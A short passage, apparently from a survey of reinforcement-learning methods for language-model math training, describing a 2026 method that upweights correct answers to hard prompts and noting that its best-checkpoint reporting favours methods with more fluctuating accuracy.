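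Some methods add such weights on purpose. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantages of correct responses to hard prompts within dynamic sampling, and compares the result with GRPO, DAPO and another variant on 17,000 mathematics problems. It reports each method's best checkpoint from 200 training steps, which favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more.
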